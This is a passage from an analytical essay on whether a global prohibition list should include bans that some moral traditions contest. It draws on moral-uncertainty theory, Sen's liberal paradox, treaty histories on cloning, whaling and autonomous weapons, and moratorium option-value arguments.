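Followers of a tradition can condemn an act without wanting the police to stop it. Pius XI told priests to correct Catholics who used contraception, but he told governments to protect fetuses by law. The Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom in 1965, so it would probably not ask an enforcer to pursue apostates today. Other delegates might. Pakistan's penal code, for example, still allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad.

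Secular traditions would add their own entries, such as meat production. If one delegate demanded a ban on contraception and another, who feared overpopulation, demanded a ban on large families, many couples would have little choice but abstinence. (Pius XI permitted that, provided both spouses agreed.)

The rule also doesn't account for catastrophes that a ban could cause. A liberal might think it catastrophic to forbid people everywhere to leave their religion, but the rule lets delegates demand only bans, not freedoms. It therefore favors the most restrictive view on each question, as long as the people who hold that view are alarmed enough.

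### When a tiny probability decides everything

The argument from moral uncertainty can make the list grow even faster. With a likely benefit of 10 points and a feared catastrophe of −1,000, a credence of about 1 percent was enough to justify a ban. If the catastrophe is worth −1 trillion, a credence of one in 100 billion is enough. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gave this theory very little credence might still have to arrange her whole life around not killing insects, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*.

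The problem is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9 percent. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of winning anything, and dies that night.

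Each trade looks sensible, but the whole series looks absurd. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, so that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. It may be *timid*, so that a slightly riskier gamble is sometimes not worth taking, however much larger the prize. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

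The same paradox arises for harms. A person who is reckless about suffering would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger number of years. A delegate makes a similar choice when she accepts a ban with serious drawbacks because of a fear she finds almost impossible to believe.

She might hope to escape by giving most of her credence to moderate views. Beckstead and Thomas show that this will not help if she ranks gambles by expected utility, as each view she takes seriously does, and respects any agreement among those views. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

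*u* = *α₁u₁* + *α₂u₂* + … + *αₙuₙ*,

where every weight *α* is positive. If even one view sets no limit on how good things can get, her total has no limit either, so she is reckless too. The proof does not require her to know the exchange rate between the views. Beckstead and Thomas accept that someone could reasonably treat this result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty.

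Religious stakes make the problem worse because they can be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, and that infinite harms raise similar problems. If apostasy might lead to eternal damnation, a delegate who reasoned this way would accept any earthly harm to make damnation less likely. If two religions each taught that members of the other were damned, she would choose whichever ban saved more souls in expectation, regardless of its effects on anyone's life before death.

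Some methods of handling moral uncertainty resist fanaticism, but *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that expected choiceworthiness and "maximin" are both vulnerable to it. Maximin judges each option by the view that rates it lowest, which is close to letting one tradition demand a ban. Choosing the option with the highest median rating avoids fanaticism completely, but a delegate who used this method would also ignore a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

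A *trimmed mean* is a compromise that discards the most extreme ratings before averaging the rest. Suppose a delegate discards the lowest and highest 10 percent, weighted by credence. A 5 percent credence in the catastrophe worth −1,000 then has no effect. If her credence is 15 percent, 5 points of it remain after trimming, and the expected harm of 50 easily exceeds the remaining benefit of 7.5. This seems more reasonable than either extreme, but the delegates would have to agree on how much to trim, and followers of a tradition whose fears fell just below the cutoff would have cause to complain.

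Letting an unlikely view decide is not fanatical if all the other views rank the options equally, since it can reasonably break the tie. A contested ban is different because it would be harmful according to at least one major value system.

### Rewards for exaggeration

So far the delegates have reported their fears honestly. Suppose one of them wants digital minds limited to level 2 on the scale from 0 to 10, but thinks that only levels above 7 would be catastrophic. If she says so, and nobody else reports a lower threshold, the limit will be 7. If she instead claims that anything above 2 would be catastrophic, the limit will be 2, as she wanted.

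Every delegate has the same incentive to exaggerate, so the new rule would tend to end up working like the single-objector rule. The single-objector rule, like the uncontested-only rule, at least gives delegates with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie. The new rule gives them a reason to exaggerate because it adds the catastrophe requirement, which was supposed to keep the list short.

Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Within each tradition, hard-liners who call an act an abomination could get it banned worldwide, while moderates who call it regrettable but tolerable would give up a chance to stop it. The hard-liners would probably gain influence over time.

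Newberry and Ord compare expected choiceworthiness to range voting, in which voters score each option and the highest total wins. Someone weighing theories in her own head can assume that the scores are honest, but people drafting a convention can't assume this about the parties' scores. Newberry and Ord's moral parliament reduces the problem by fixing each theory's share of the seats in advance, so a theory that treats more decisions as emergencies gains no overall influence.

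The convention could copy this feature by giving each tradition, say, three demands for a ban. Delegates would then have to save them for what they feared most. However, a tradition that correctly foresaw four catastrophes could prevent only three of them, and a tradition that split in two would get six demands between its halves.

### Which traditions count as major?

If demands are limited, it matters even more which traditions can make them. Three possible tests are how many adherents a tradition has, how long it has lasted and how good its reasons are.

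Counting adherents favors Christianity, Islam and Hinduism, along with any group that grows quickly. It works against small groups that are ahead of their time. Quakers in Pennsylvania forbade their members to own slaves in 1776, when most larger churches still tolerated slavery. The result also depends on how the convention groups people. Anglican bishops cautiously accepted contraception in 1930, a few months before Pius XI condemned it. If Christianity counts as one tradition, someone has to decide who speaks for it, and if every denomination counts separately, many may be too small to qualify.

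A test based on how long a tradition has lasted favors old religions over utilitarianism, the animal rights movement and modern environmentalism. It is especially unhelpful for new technologies such as digital minds, which no tradition has had centuries to consider. Pius XI appealed to an "uninterrupted Christian tradition" against contraception just as other Christians were abandoning that position. Long survival may be evidence of wisdom, but it can also result from coercion. A religion that punishes apostates is likely to keep more of its members, so this test could reward the practices that many delegates would want to prevent.

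Judging the quality of a tradition's reasons favors whoever does the judging, even if it seems fairer. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's suggestion that utilitarians could ignore distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian panel that did this would exclude most religious objections, and a Catholic panel using its own standards would presumably exclude different ones.

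Judges could instead assess only how carefully a tradition's thinkers argue, but this would exclude very little. Aquinas, for example, stated the best objection to his own view of blasphemy before answering it.

Expert opinion can also be badly wrong. In *Casti Connubii* (1930), Pius XI condemned laws that let governments sterilize people they expected to have "defective" children. The United States Supreme Court had upheld such a law three years earlier, and many scientists and reformers supported eugenics. A panel of respected experts at the time might have dismissed his objection to these laws along with his objection to contraception.

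### Should objections to other people's conduct count?

Another way to shorten the list is to ignore people's wishes about what others do in private. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen begins with the complaint that majority rule is illiberal because a "nosey" majority could dictate how someone sleeps or paints their walls. Under the proposed rule, a single nosy tradition could do the same.

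Sen showed that liberty can conflict even with unanimity. In his famous example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel with a reputation for obscenity. Two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, rank what might happen to it:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

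Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it, while Lewd likes the thought of Prude having to read it. If people may decide for themselves what to read, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it" because Prude doesn't want to read it, and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it" because Lewd does. But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Every option loses to another, so no choice respects both their liberty and their unanimous preference.

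The conflict disappears if only each person's wishes about their own reading count. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not. Sen concluded that unanimity is not acceptable as a universal rule. Chang prefers to keep the unanimity rule and let people trade their rights away, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Similarly, a tradition that disliked other people's conduct could offer them something in return for changing it, but could not simply demand a ban.

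The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a general reason to disregard such wishes. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about what someone gets for themselves, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. As Chang explains, a white applicant's support for a law school's exclusion of Black students is a personal preference if he supports it because it improves his own chances of a place, and an external one if he supports it because he despises them. Dworkin also counted moral disapproval of contraception as external.

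Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a kind of double counting, because people's chances of getting what they want would then depend on how much others respect their way of life. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, which denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, but he agrees that a liberal theory should exclude some external preferences completely. If hatred of a minority merely counted for less, the hatred of a large enough majority could still outweigh everything the minority suffered.

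*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) notes that Joel Feinberg had a different reason for excluding moralistic preferences, namely that laws enforcing them take away people's autonomy. This is a good argument against global bans on contraception and blasphemy, but it is less clear how it applies to an act that may destroy someone else's autonomy.

On Dworkin's definition, a free person's wish to end slavery is an external preference. Ignoring it does little damage as long as the enslaved people's own wishes count. But with embryos and digital minds, people disagree about whether there is anyone whose wishes or interests could count. If delegates ignore both the objectors and the supposed victims, they have decided that there are no victims.

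In *Dignitas Personae*, the Vatican presents its objection to embryo research as a defense of people "who have no voice" and compares it to the Church's earlier defense of oppressed workers. Quoting an earlier encyclical, it argues that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" is enough to justify an absolute ban on killing embryos. A defender of digital minds could use almost the same words. Neither objector is simply being nosy, but both must explain how low the probability could fall before a ban was no longer justified.

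### What contested bans do to the enforcer

An enforcer has to watch people more closely and use force more often when they reject a ban, because they have reasons to evade it, while people who accept a ban mostly obey it without supervision. The enforcer would need to inspect laboratories to stop embryo research, control pharmacies and investigate what couples do at home to stop contraception, and monitor speech everywhere to stop blasphemy. Those powers could be used for other purposes if the enforcer malfunctioned or someone gained control of it.

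Powerful countries might also refuse to join, or leave while they still could, as some governments have done with treaties. Suppose five powers must all take part, and each contested ban has an independent 5 percent chance of driving away each power. The chance of losing at least one power is then about 23 percent with one contested ban and about 92 percent with ten. These numbers are only illustrative, and the risk would be lower if several bans offended the same country. If the list collapsed over contraception, it would also stop protecting people from pandemic weapons.

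If the enforcer is strong enough to stop anyone from leaving, mistakes become harder to correct. Under the proposed rule, a ban would stay in force as long as one major tradition still considered its absence catastrophic, even if everyone else had changed their minds. Bans on blasphemy or apostasy would be especially hard to repeal, because arguing against them might itself violate them. If a convention had adopted Aquinas's views on unbelief, the Church might never have had the debates that led it to accept religious freedom.

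### Would a stricter threshold help?

Supporters of the proposal can reply that alarm alone should never be enough for a ban. They could require a tradition to show that an act has victims who have not consented, and that the harm would be irreversible and very large in scale. That would make exaggeration harder, because a delegate would have to describe a particular kind of harm instead of just saying how appalled she was.

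Blasphemy fails this test by Aquinas's own account. He accepted that murder does more harm than blasphemy, but held that a sin's gravity depends more on the sinner's intention than on the sin's effects. The delegates could therefore leave blasphemy off the list without telling Aquinas's followers they were wrong about its gravity.

A believer could answer that blasphemy leads other people to lose their faith, and with it their salvation. Blasphemy would then have victims and cause permanent harm on an enormous scale. To keep it off the list, the delegates would have to demand evidence that people outside the religion could assess. This is a sensible requirement for a global enforcer, but it is not neutral between religious and secular outlooks.

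Embryo research is a much harder case. If embryos are persons, the research kills people who never consented, and laboratories could kill very large numbers of them. The delegates might count only beings that could plausibly feel something, much as Birch does with his sentience candidates. This would exclude the very early embryos researchers typically use, which have no nervous system, and might include some digital minds. But the Catholic objection depends on the embryo being human, not on what it can feel, so the delegates would have rejected its central premise before hearing the case.

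They could instead interpret irreversibility more strictly and ban only practices that a later convention could not stop. Embryo research would then stay off the list, since any future government could end it, but settling distant galaxies might be banned. Unfortunately, slavery would stay off the list too, because governments were eventually able to abolish it, even though abolition came too late for the people who had already died enslaved.

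## What have treaties done with bans that some states rejected?

Diplomats have often had to choose between a short list of bans that every government would accept and a longer one that some would reject. No treaty has created a global enforcer, but past negotiations give some idea of how contested bans fare. Four especially relevant negotiations concerned human cloning, the weapons covered by the Rome Statute (the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court), commercial whaling, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

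| | What most states accepted | What they disputed | What they left out | Whose practice continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning, 2001–2005 | A ban on cloning to produce a child | A ban on cloning embryos for research | Both bans, since no treaty resulted | Countries that allowed research cloning |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | Punishing the use of poison, gas and expanding bullets | Punishing the use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons and, until 2017, biological weapons | Nuclear powers |
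| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Some limits on catches | A complete halt to commercial whaling | Nothing, but members could exempt themselves | Norway, and later Iceland and Japan |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | More talks, to end by 2028 | Negotiating binding rules | Any commitment to prohibitions | States developing the weapons |

### How an agreed ban on cloning failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a child. Almost every government opposed it, but they disagreed about research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, France and Germany left research cloning for later because they thought a full ban could not win consensus.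 Both had already outlawed research cloning at home, and their treaty would have let any other country do the same.

The proposal was close to the uncontested-only rule, and the countries that blocked it wanted a broader ban. The United States, Spain and the Vatican, a UN observer, favored a treaty against all human cloning. By the fall of 2002, about 40 countries supported including research cloning in the ban, enough to prevent a consensus on the narrower text.

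Early in 2003 the German parliament told the government to change its position on the cloning treaty it was promoting. Many members, particularly Greens and Christian Democrats, were unhappy that the treaty "appeared to sanction, at least indirectly" research cloning, as the Center for Genetics and Society puts it. If governments banned reproductive cloning and did not mention research cloning, people might conclude that they had considered research cloning and found it acceptable.

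Supporters of research cloning soon gave this worry some basis. The original proposal had not mentioned research cloning, but Belgium and its allies now wanted the treaty to affirm it explicitly. Costa Rica led the rival proposal for a total ban. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. Some governments that voted for delay banned research cloning themselves but doubted that useful negotiations could begin amid such a bitter dispute.

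After that vote, a binding treaty had almost no chance. Italy eventually proposed a non-binding declaration to replace both proposals. It asked governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and the protection of life. A government that saw no such conflict in research cloning could perhaps sign the declaration and continue to allow it. But the British delegate refused to support wording that others could interpret as a total ban.

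The explanations of vote in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) show how little the declaration settled. The committee approved it by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. Belgium and China announced that they did not consider themselves bound, while Britain and Japan said that research cloning would continue under their own laws. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning but voted against the text because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. On March 8, 2005, the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. (The Center for Genetics and Society gives 87 votes in favor.)

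The dispute therefore prevented a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone had wanted to prohibit. Finland's delegate regretted that three years of negotiations had not produced the convention the committee was supposed to write. Singapore's delegate complained that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" a unanimous concern.

It is hard to know how much harm this did. Many countries have passed their own bans on reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced good evidence that a cloned child exists. Research cloning went ahead, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. The American government had campaigned for a worldwide ban on this work, but Congress never passed a national one.

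The same kind of failure could be much more serious for a prohibition list. Supporters of a contested ban might refuse to accept any list without it, hoping to get it included. One side tried this tactic at the UN, but the other did not give in, and neither ban became binding. If delegates did the same with a ban on enslaving digital minds, they could also lose the ban on pandemic weapons.

A statement by the drafters that they took no position on research cloning would have resolved the German complaint about appearances, but it would not have satisfied delegates who objected to the practice itself. The American representative said in 2005 that nobody should produce a human life to destroy it for someone else's benefit. Diplomats looked for compromises throughout 2003, but each one was too permissive for one side, too restrictive for the other, or both.

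### Nuclear weapons at the Rome conference

Delegates meeting in Rome in 1998 had a similar dispute but saved their treaty. They were deciding which weapons a soldier or leader could go to prison for using. The nuclear powers would not accept a list that included nuclear weapons, and the International Court of Justice had found two years earlier that no comprehensive rule prohibited them. India, which had tested its own nuclear weapons weeks before, proposed including them anyway.

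The obvious compromise was to leave out nuclear weapons and include biological and chemical ones, which other treaties already banned. Several non-nuclear states objected that the International Criminal Court would then punish the use of weapons of mass destruction that poorer countries could afford, while ignoring those of the great powers. The final text named none of the three but kept older prohibitions on poison, poisonous gases and similar substances, and bullets that expand in the body. Most lawyers think the wording on gases covers chemical weapons, but the list contained no ban on biological weapons.

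Here too, an agreed ban was lost because of a contested one. The damage was smaller because the conference still adopted the rest of the statute, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also still prohibited countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. But the new statute had no specific crime for which the court could try people who used them.

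The statute does contain a broader clause on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. It applies only to weapons that are subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex, which the member states have never adopted.

The Rome Statute leaves nuclear weapons off its list of banned weapons, but the International Criminal Court can still prosecute someone for deliberately attacking civilians with any weapon, including a nuclear one. Governments interpreted the omission in opposite ways. When France ratified the statute, it declared that the article on war crimes concerned only conventional weapons and could neither regulate nor prohibit the use of nuclear ones. New Zealand declared that limiting the article to conventional weapons would be inconsistent with the principles of humanitarian law.

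A prohibition list could also combine specific bans with general ones. A general ban on creating astronomical suffering, such as the one Forethought proposes, might cover some abuses of digital minds even if the delegates could not agree to ban those abuses specifically. Someone would then have to decide which acts the general ban covered. If the enforcer decided, it would have much more power than the short list appears to give it.

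Later amendments restored many of the bans that most states had accepted all along. In 2010 the members extended the bans on poison, gas and expanding bullets to civil wars. In 2017 they added bans on biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. If a member has not accepted an amendment, the court cannot prosecute the new crime when that member's nationals commit it or when it takes place on that member's territory.

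Nuclear weapons are still missing from the list. Mexico proposed adding them in 2009, but the members have not done so. Even the agreed ban on biological weapons took 19 years to get onto the list. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but that ban is contested, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### A whaling ban that passed over objections

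In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to ban commercial whaling by reducing the catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The commission had set catch limits since the 1940s. Changing these limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast, and the supporters had 78 percent.

The ban could pass without unanimity partly because it did not bind everyone. Under the commission's founding treaty, a member that objects to a rule change by the deadline is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Peru withdrew its objection the next year, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, though it was legally free to continue. Norway also stopped for several years but resumed in 1993, and has recently killed about 500 minke whales a year.

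Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened to restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. It then killed whales under scientific research permits, which the treaty allows. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's program in the Antarctic did not qualify as science. Japan asked the commission in 2018 to allow some commercial whaling. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

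Iceland had not objected to the whaling ban in 1982, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Even with these exceptions, catches fell sharply. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s, and in recent decades they have usually killed between 1,000 and 2,000. Those totals include subsistence hunts by Indigenous peoples, which the ban does not cover. Japan's departure did not reverse the trend. Japan ended its Antarctic hunt when it left, and its yearly catch fell from roughly 500 or 600 whales to about 300, all in its own waters.

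The moratorium was one of several causes of the decline in whaling. Catches had already fallen far since the 1960s, as stocks collapsed and the commission tightened its limits. Demand for whale products was shrinking too, and American trade threats may have influenced Japan more than the vote did. But the moratorium gave the United States a specific rule to enforce with those threats, and it made whaling exceptional even for the countries that continued it. A rule that listed only uncontested bans would have excluded the moratorium, because seven members opposed it.

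The vote also shows how people can exploit a supermajority rule by recruiting new members. The commission had fewer than 20 members in the late 1970s and more than twice as many a few years later, as countries with little or no whaling industry joined, many of them encouraged by opponents of whaling. Japan later recruited allies of its own, and critics accused it of using foreign aid to do so. Delegate D's arrival at the imagined convention illustrates the same tactic, except that here both sides could use it.

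Once the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling was in force, lifting it required a three-quarters vote. When members adopted the ban in 1982, they promised to reassess it by 1990. In 2006 the commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the ban was no longer necessary, but that majority was too small to lift it, and it remains in force. Delegates who accept a contested ban because someone promises to review it later should therefore ask how many votes it would take to end it.

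### Can governments agree on limits for AI?

Campaigners for limits on artificial intelligence have usually started with the bans that seem easiest to agree on. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that would prevent "universally unacceptable risks". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its organizers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which is almost the same as the rule of listing only uncontested bans.

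The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples that might attract broad support. One is keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have already accepted in principle. Another is a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted that principle. But they did so in a non-binding recommendation, which a government could support without reducing its surveillance. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the binding, enforceable agreement the campaign asked for.

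A third example is a ban on killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control. Governments have been trying to agree on one for years, mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. At a review conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to limit such weapons.

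*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban. That would probably have been enough under the whaling commission's rules, but the conference required consensus, so one country could block any decision. Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are not neutral, but his account of the drafts is unusually detailed. By Thursday evening, the text had alternatives for every important term, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol", the convention's word for a binding addition.

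During Friday night the majority made several concessions. It first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts and a presumption that the result would be a protocol, then dropped the presumption. At around 2:00 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

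The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, again by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. The parties did not commit to binding rules, and Russia and the United States can each veto them later.

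Geo News reports that countries are already building and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widespread. If the weapons become common before 2028, more armies will have a reason to oppose a ban.

The majority could try a forum without a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the support for such a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote but do not bind governments. Supporters could also write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might also lack the countries whose weapons matter most.

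States can remain divided after a vote. Four days after the Geneva conference ended, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft contained no red lines and mostly concerned the UN's role in the discussions, yet fewer than half of the participating countries supported it.

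### What would change if nobody could leave?

All four cases involve disputes that were already known to be difficult, so they cannot show how often a contested ban ruins an agreed one. Other negotiations have gone better. Every UN member state eventually joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and funding for poorer countries and the arrival of substitutes helped bring this about. A fair estimate would require a much larger sample that included successes that drew little attention.

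The parties were also governments, whose votes are an imperfect guide to moral opinion. France opposed the cloning declaration although it prohibited both kinds of cloning at home. Russia probably resists rules on autonomous weapons more for military advantage than because of any moral tradition. If vetoes belonged to value systems rather than governments, a ban on those weapons might face less opposition. It might still fail, since some ethicists argue that machines could distinguish soldiers from civilians better than frightened people do.

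The largest difference between these treaties and a global prohibition list is that states could refuse to join the treaties, and could usually leave them. Burundi and the Philippines left the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began examining killings in their countries. The crimes in question, such as murder on a large scale, are among the least contested. Governments may therefore try to escape even an uncontested list once someone enforces it against them.

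An enforcer that prevented exit would make each ban on the list far more effective. Norway could not have used an objection to exempt itself from the whaling moratorium, and Japan could not have withdrawn. But both countries would have known this in 1982 and had much more reason to stop the vote or prevent the enforcer's creation. Under such an enforcer, a contested ban would therefore probably achieve more than the whaling moratorium did but be harder to pass.

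Permanent membership would also make each omission matter more. German legislators worried about the message a treaty would send even though their country could have left it and any later conference could have added to it. Delegates drafting a list for every future society would have more reason to fight over each omission, especially if the people who benefited from it could block later additions.

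Under Neyman's watchman, objectors could presumably still use trade to discourage an act that stayed off the list, as the United States did when it threatened Japan's fishing industry. Such pressure works only on people who need something from the objectors. It might restrain a company that sells the labor of digital minds to its neighbors, but it would do little to restrain settlers in another galaxy.

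## What lies between a permanent ban and no rule?

A delegate who has to vote yes or no on a permanent ban may miss options that everyone could accept. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with two reasonable people who judge the same three laws and the option of having none:

| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A disaster | Acceptable | Excellent | A disaster |
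| Person 2 | A disaster | Acceptable | A disaster | Excellent |

Requiring a law to be everyone's first choice would leave the two people with no law, as in Gaus's example, and in this case both consider that disastrous. Neither ranks Law 1 first, but both find it acceptable. Someone with 50 percent credence in each view would probably choose it too, despite being certain that it was not the best law.

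Suppose the subject is digital minds. Law 1 allows their creation under strict welfare standards, Law 2 forbids anyone to create them, and Law 3 guarantees everyone the freedom to create as many as they like. If the convention votes only on Law 2, person 2's delegate vetoes it and no law passes. A prohibition list could include the compromise in Law 1 by forbidding "creating a digital mind without meeting these standards", but only if somebody drafts that entry and puts it to a vote.

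Compromise is easier in this example because both people dread having no law. A delegate like D, who wanted no limits on anything, would be happy with no law and so would have no reason to accept Law 1. A compromise must offer such a delegate something else or overcome their veto.

### Waiting for evidence

A moratorium stops an act for a limited time. The best argument for one comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, studied choices that destroy something irreplaceable, such as building on wild land. If people preserve the land this year, they can still build on it next year, but once they build, they cannot get the wilderness back. *Option value* is the extra value of keeping that choice open until more is known. According to Fisher and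 Hanemann's *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), anyone who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation and lean too far toward building at once.

Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to a polluted lake. If the authorities stop the pollution and then learn that the lake was in no danger, they can let the pollution resume. If they do nothing and the trout die out, another species may take over, and the trout may never return even after the water is clean. The argument doesn't depend on disliking risk. It also covers uncertainty about values, because future generations might care more or less about the lake than people do now.

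The delegate who gave 5 percent credence to a catastrophe and 5 percent to an equally enormous good expected 50 points of harm and 59 of benefit from allowing the act. By her estimates, allowing it immediately is worth 9 points and a permanent ban is worth 0. Suppose a moratorium would reduce the benefit by 1 percent, or 0.59 points, and leave the possible harm unchanged. If she learns nothing during the moratorium, she then allows the act, for an expected value of 8.41 points. If she learns which view is right, she bans the act if it would be a catastrophe and allows it otherwise, for an expected value of 58.41 points.

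Settling the question is worth 50 points, so the moratorium is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of settling it (0.59 ÷ 50). A much longer delay that used up half the benefit would need about a 31 percent chance. The remaining benefit of 29.5 points would be smaller than the expected harm, so if she learned nothing she would ban the act and get 0. Settling the question would then be worth 29.5 points, which has to make up for the 9 she could have had by allowing the act at once (9 ÷ 29.5). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that nobody gains from waiting if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

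The chance of learning something during a ban depends on what is banned. Scientists might find out whether a program can suffer, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it matters if possible people never exist, and a few more decades may not settle the question. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that information arrives with time or from separate research, whatever the authorities decide. That is doubtful for enhancement, because doctors learn the long-term effects of a treatment by giving it to people. A complete moratorium could therefore keep them from resolving the uncertainty that prompted it. Metzinger's moratorium on research that risks creating artificial consciousness might likewise slow the science that could show when to end it.

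The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay usually reduces the benefits gradually but sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Missing the opportunity is the main complaint of people who would have to wait. Someone who dies of a preventable disease in the seventh year of a ten-year moratorium has lost far more than 1 percent.

Temporary bans can also become permanent, and the whaling moratorium has remained in force decades past its promised review. If the delegate's moratorium had a 10 percent chance of settling the question, it would be worth 13.41 points. A one-in-three chance that the ban would never end, whatever the evidence showed, would lower its value to about 8.9 points, slightly less than the value of allowing the act immediately.

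To prevent this, *How to make the future better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them. MacAskill finds this especially compelling for AI rights and space resources, where he thinks nobody yet knows enough to make the right decision. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who believed that every law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill also suggests that the time limit could be measured in computation instead of years, since AI systems might do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

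The convention would still need a rule for deadlocks. If renewing the moratorium required unanimity, the most permissive delegate could end it alone, and if lifting it required unanimity, the strictest delegate could make it permanent. A majority vote at each renewal would avoid both problems. But the delegates would first have to agree to the moratorium, and under the uncontested-only rule D could veto a ten-year ban as easily as a permanent one.

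### Licenses with conditions

A license allows an act on certain conditions, as in Birch's proposal for companies that might create sentient AI. Such a company might have to admit inspectors, post the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, and show that it had not designed its minds to suffer. *How to make the future better* warns that such rules would probably need international agreement, because a country that adopted them alone would penalize its more responsible companies. A global enforcer would solve that problem but would still have to check how companies treat their AI systems, which MacAskill says seems very difficult.

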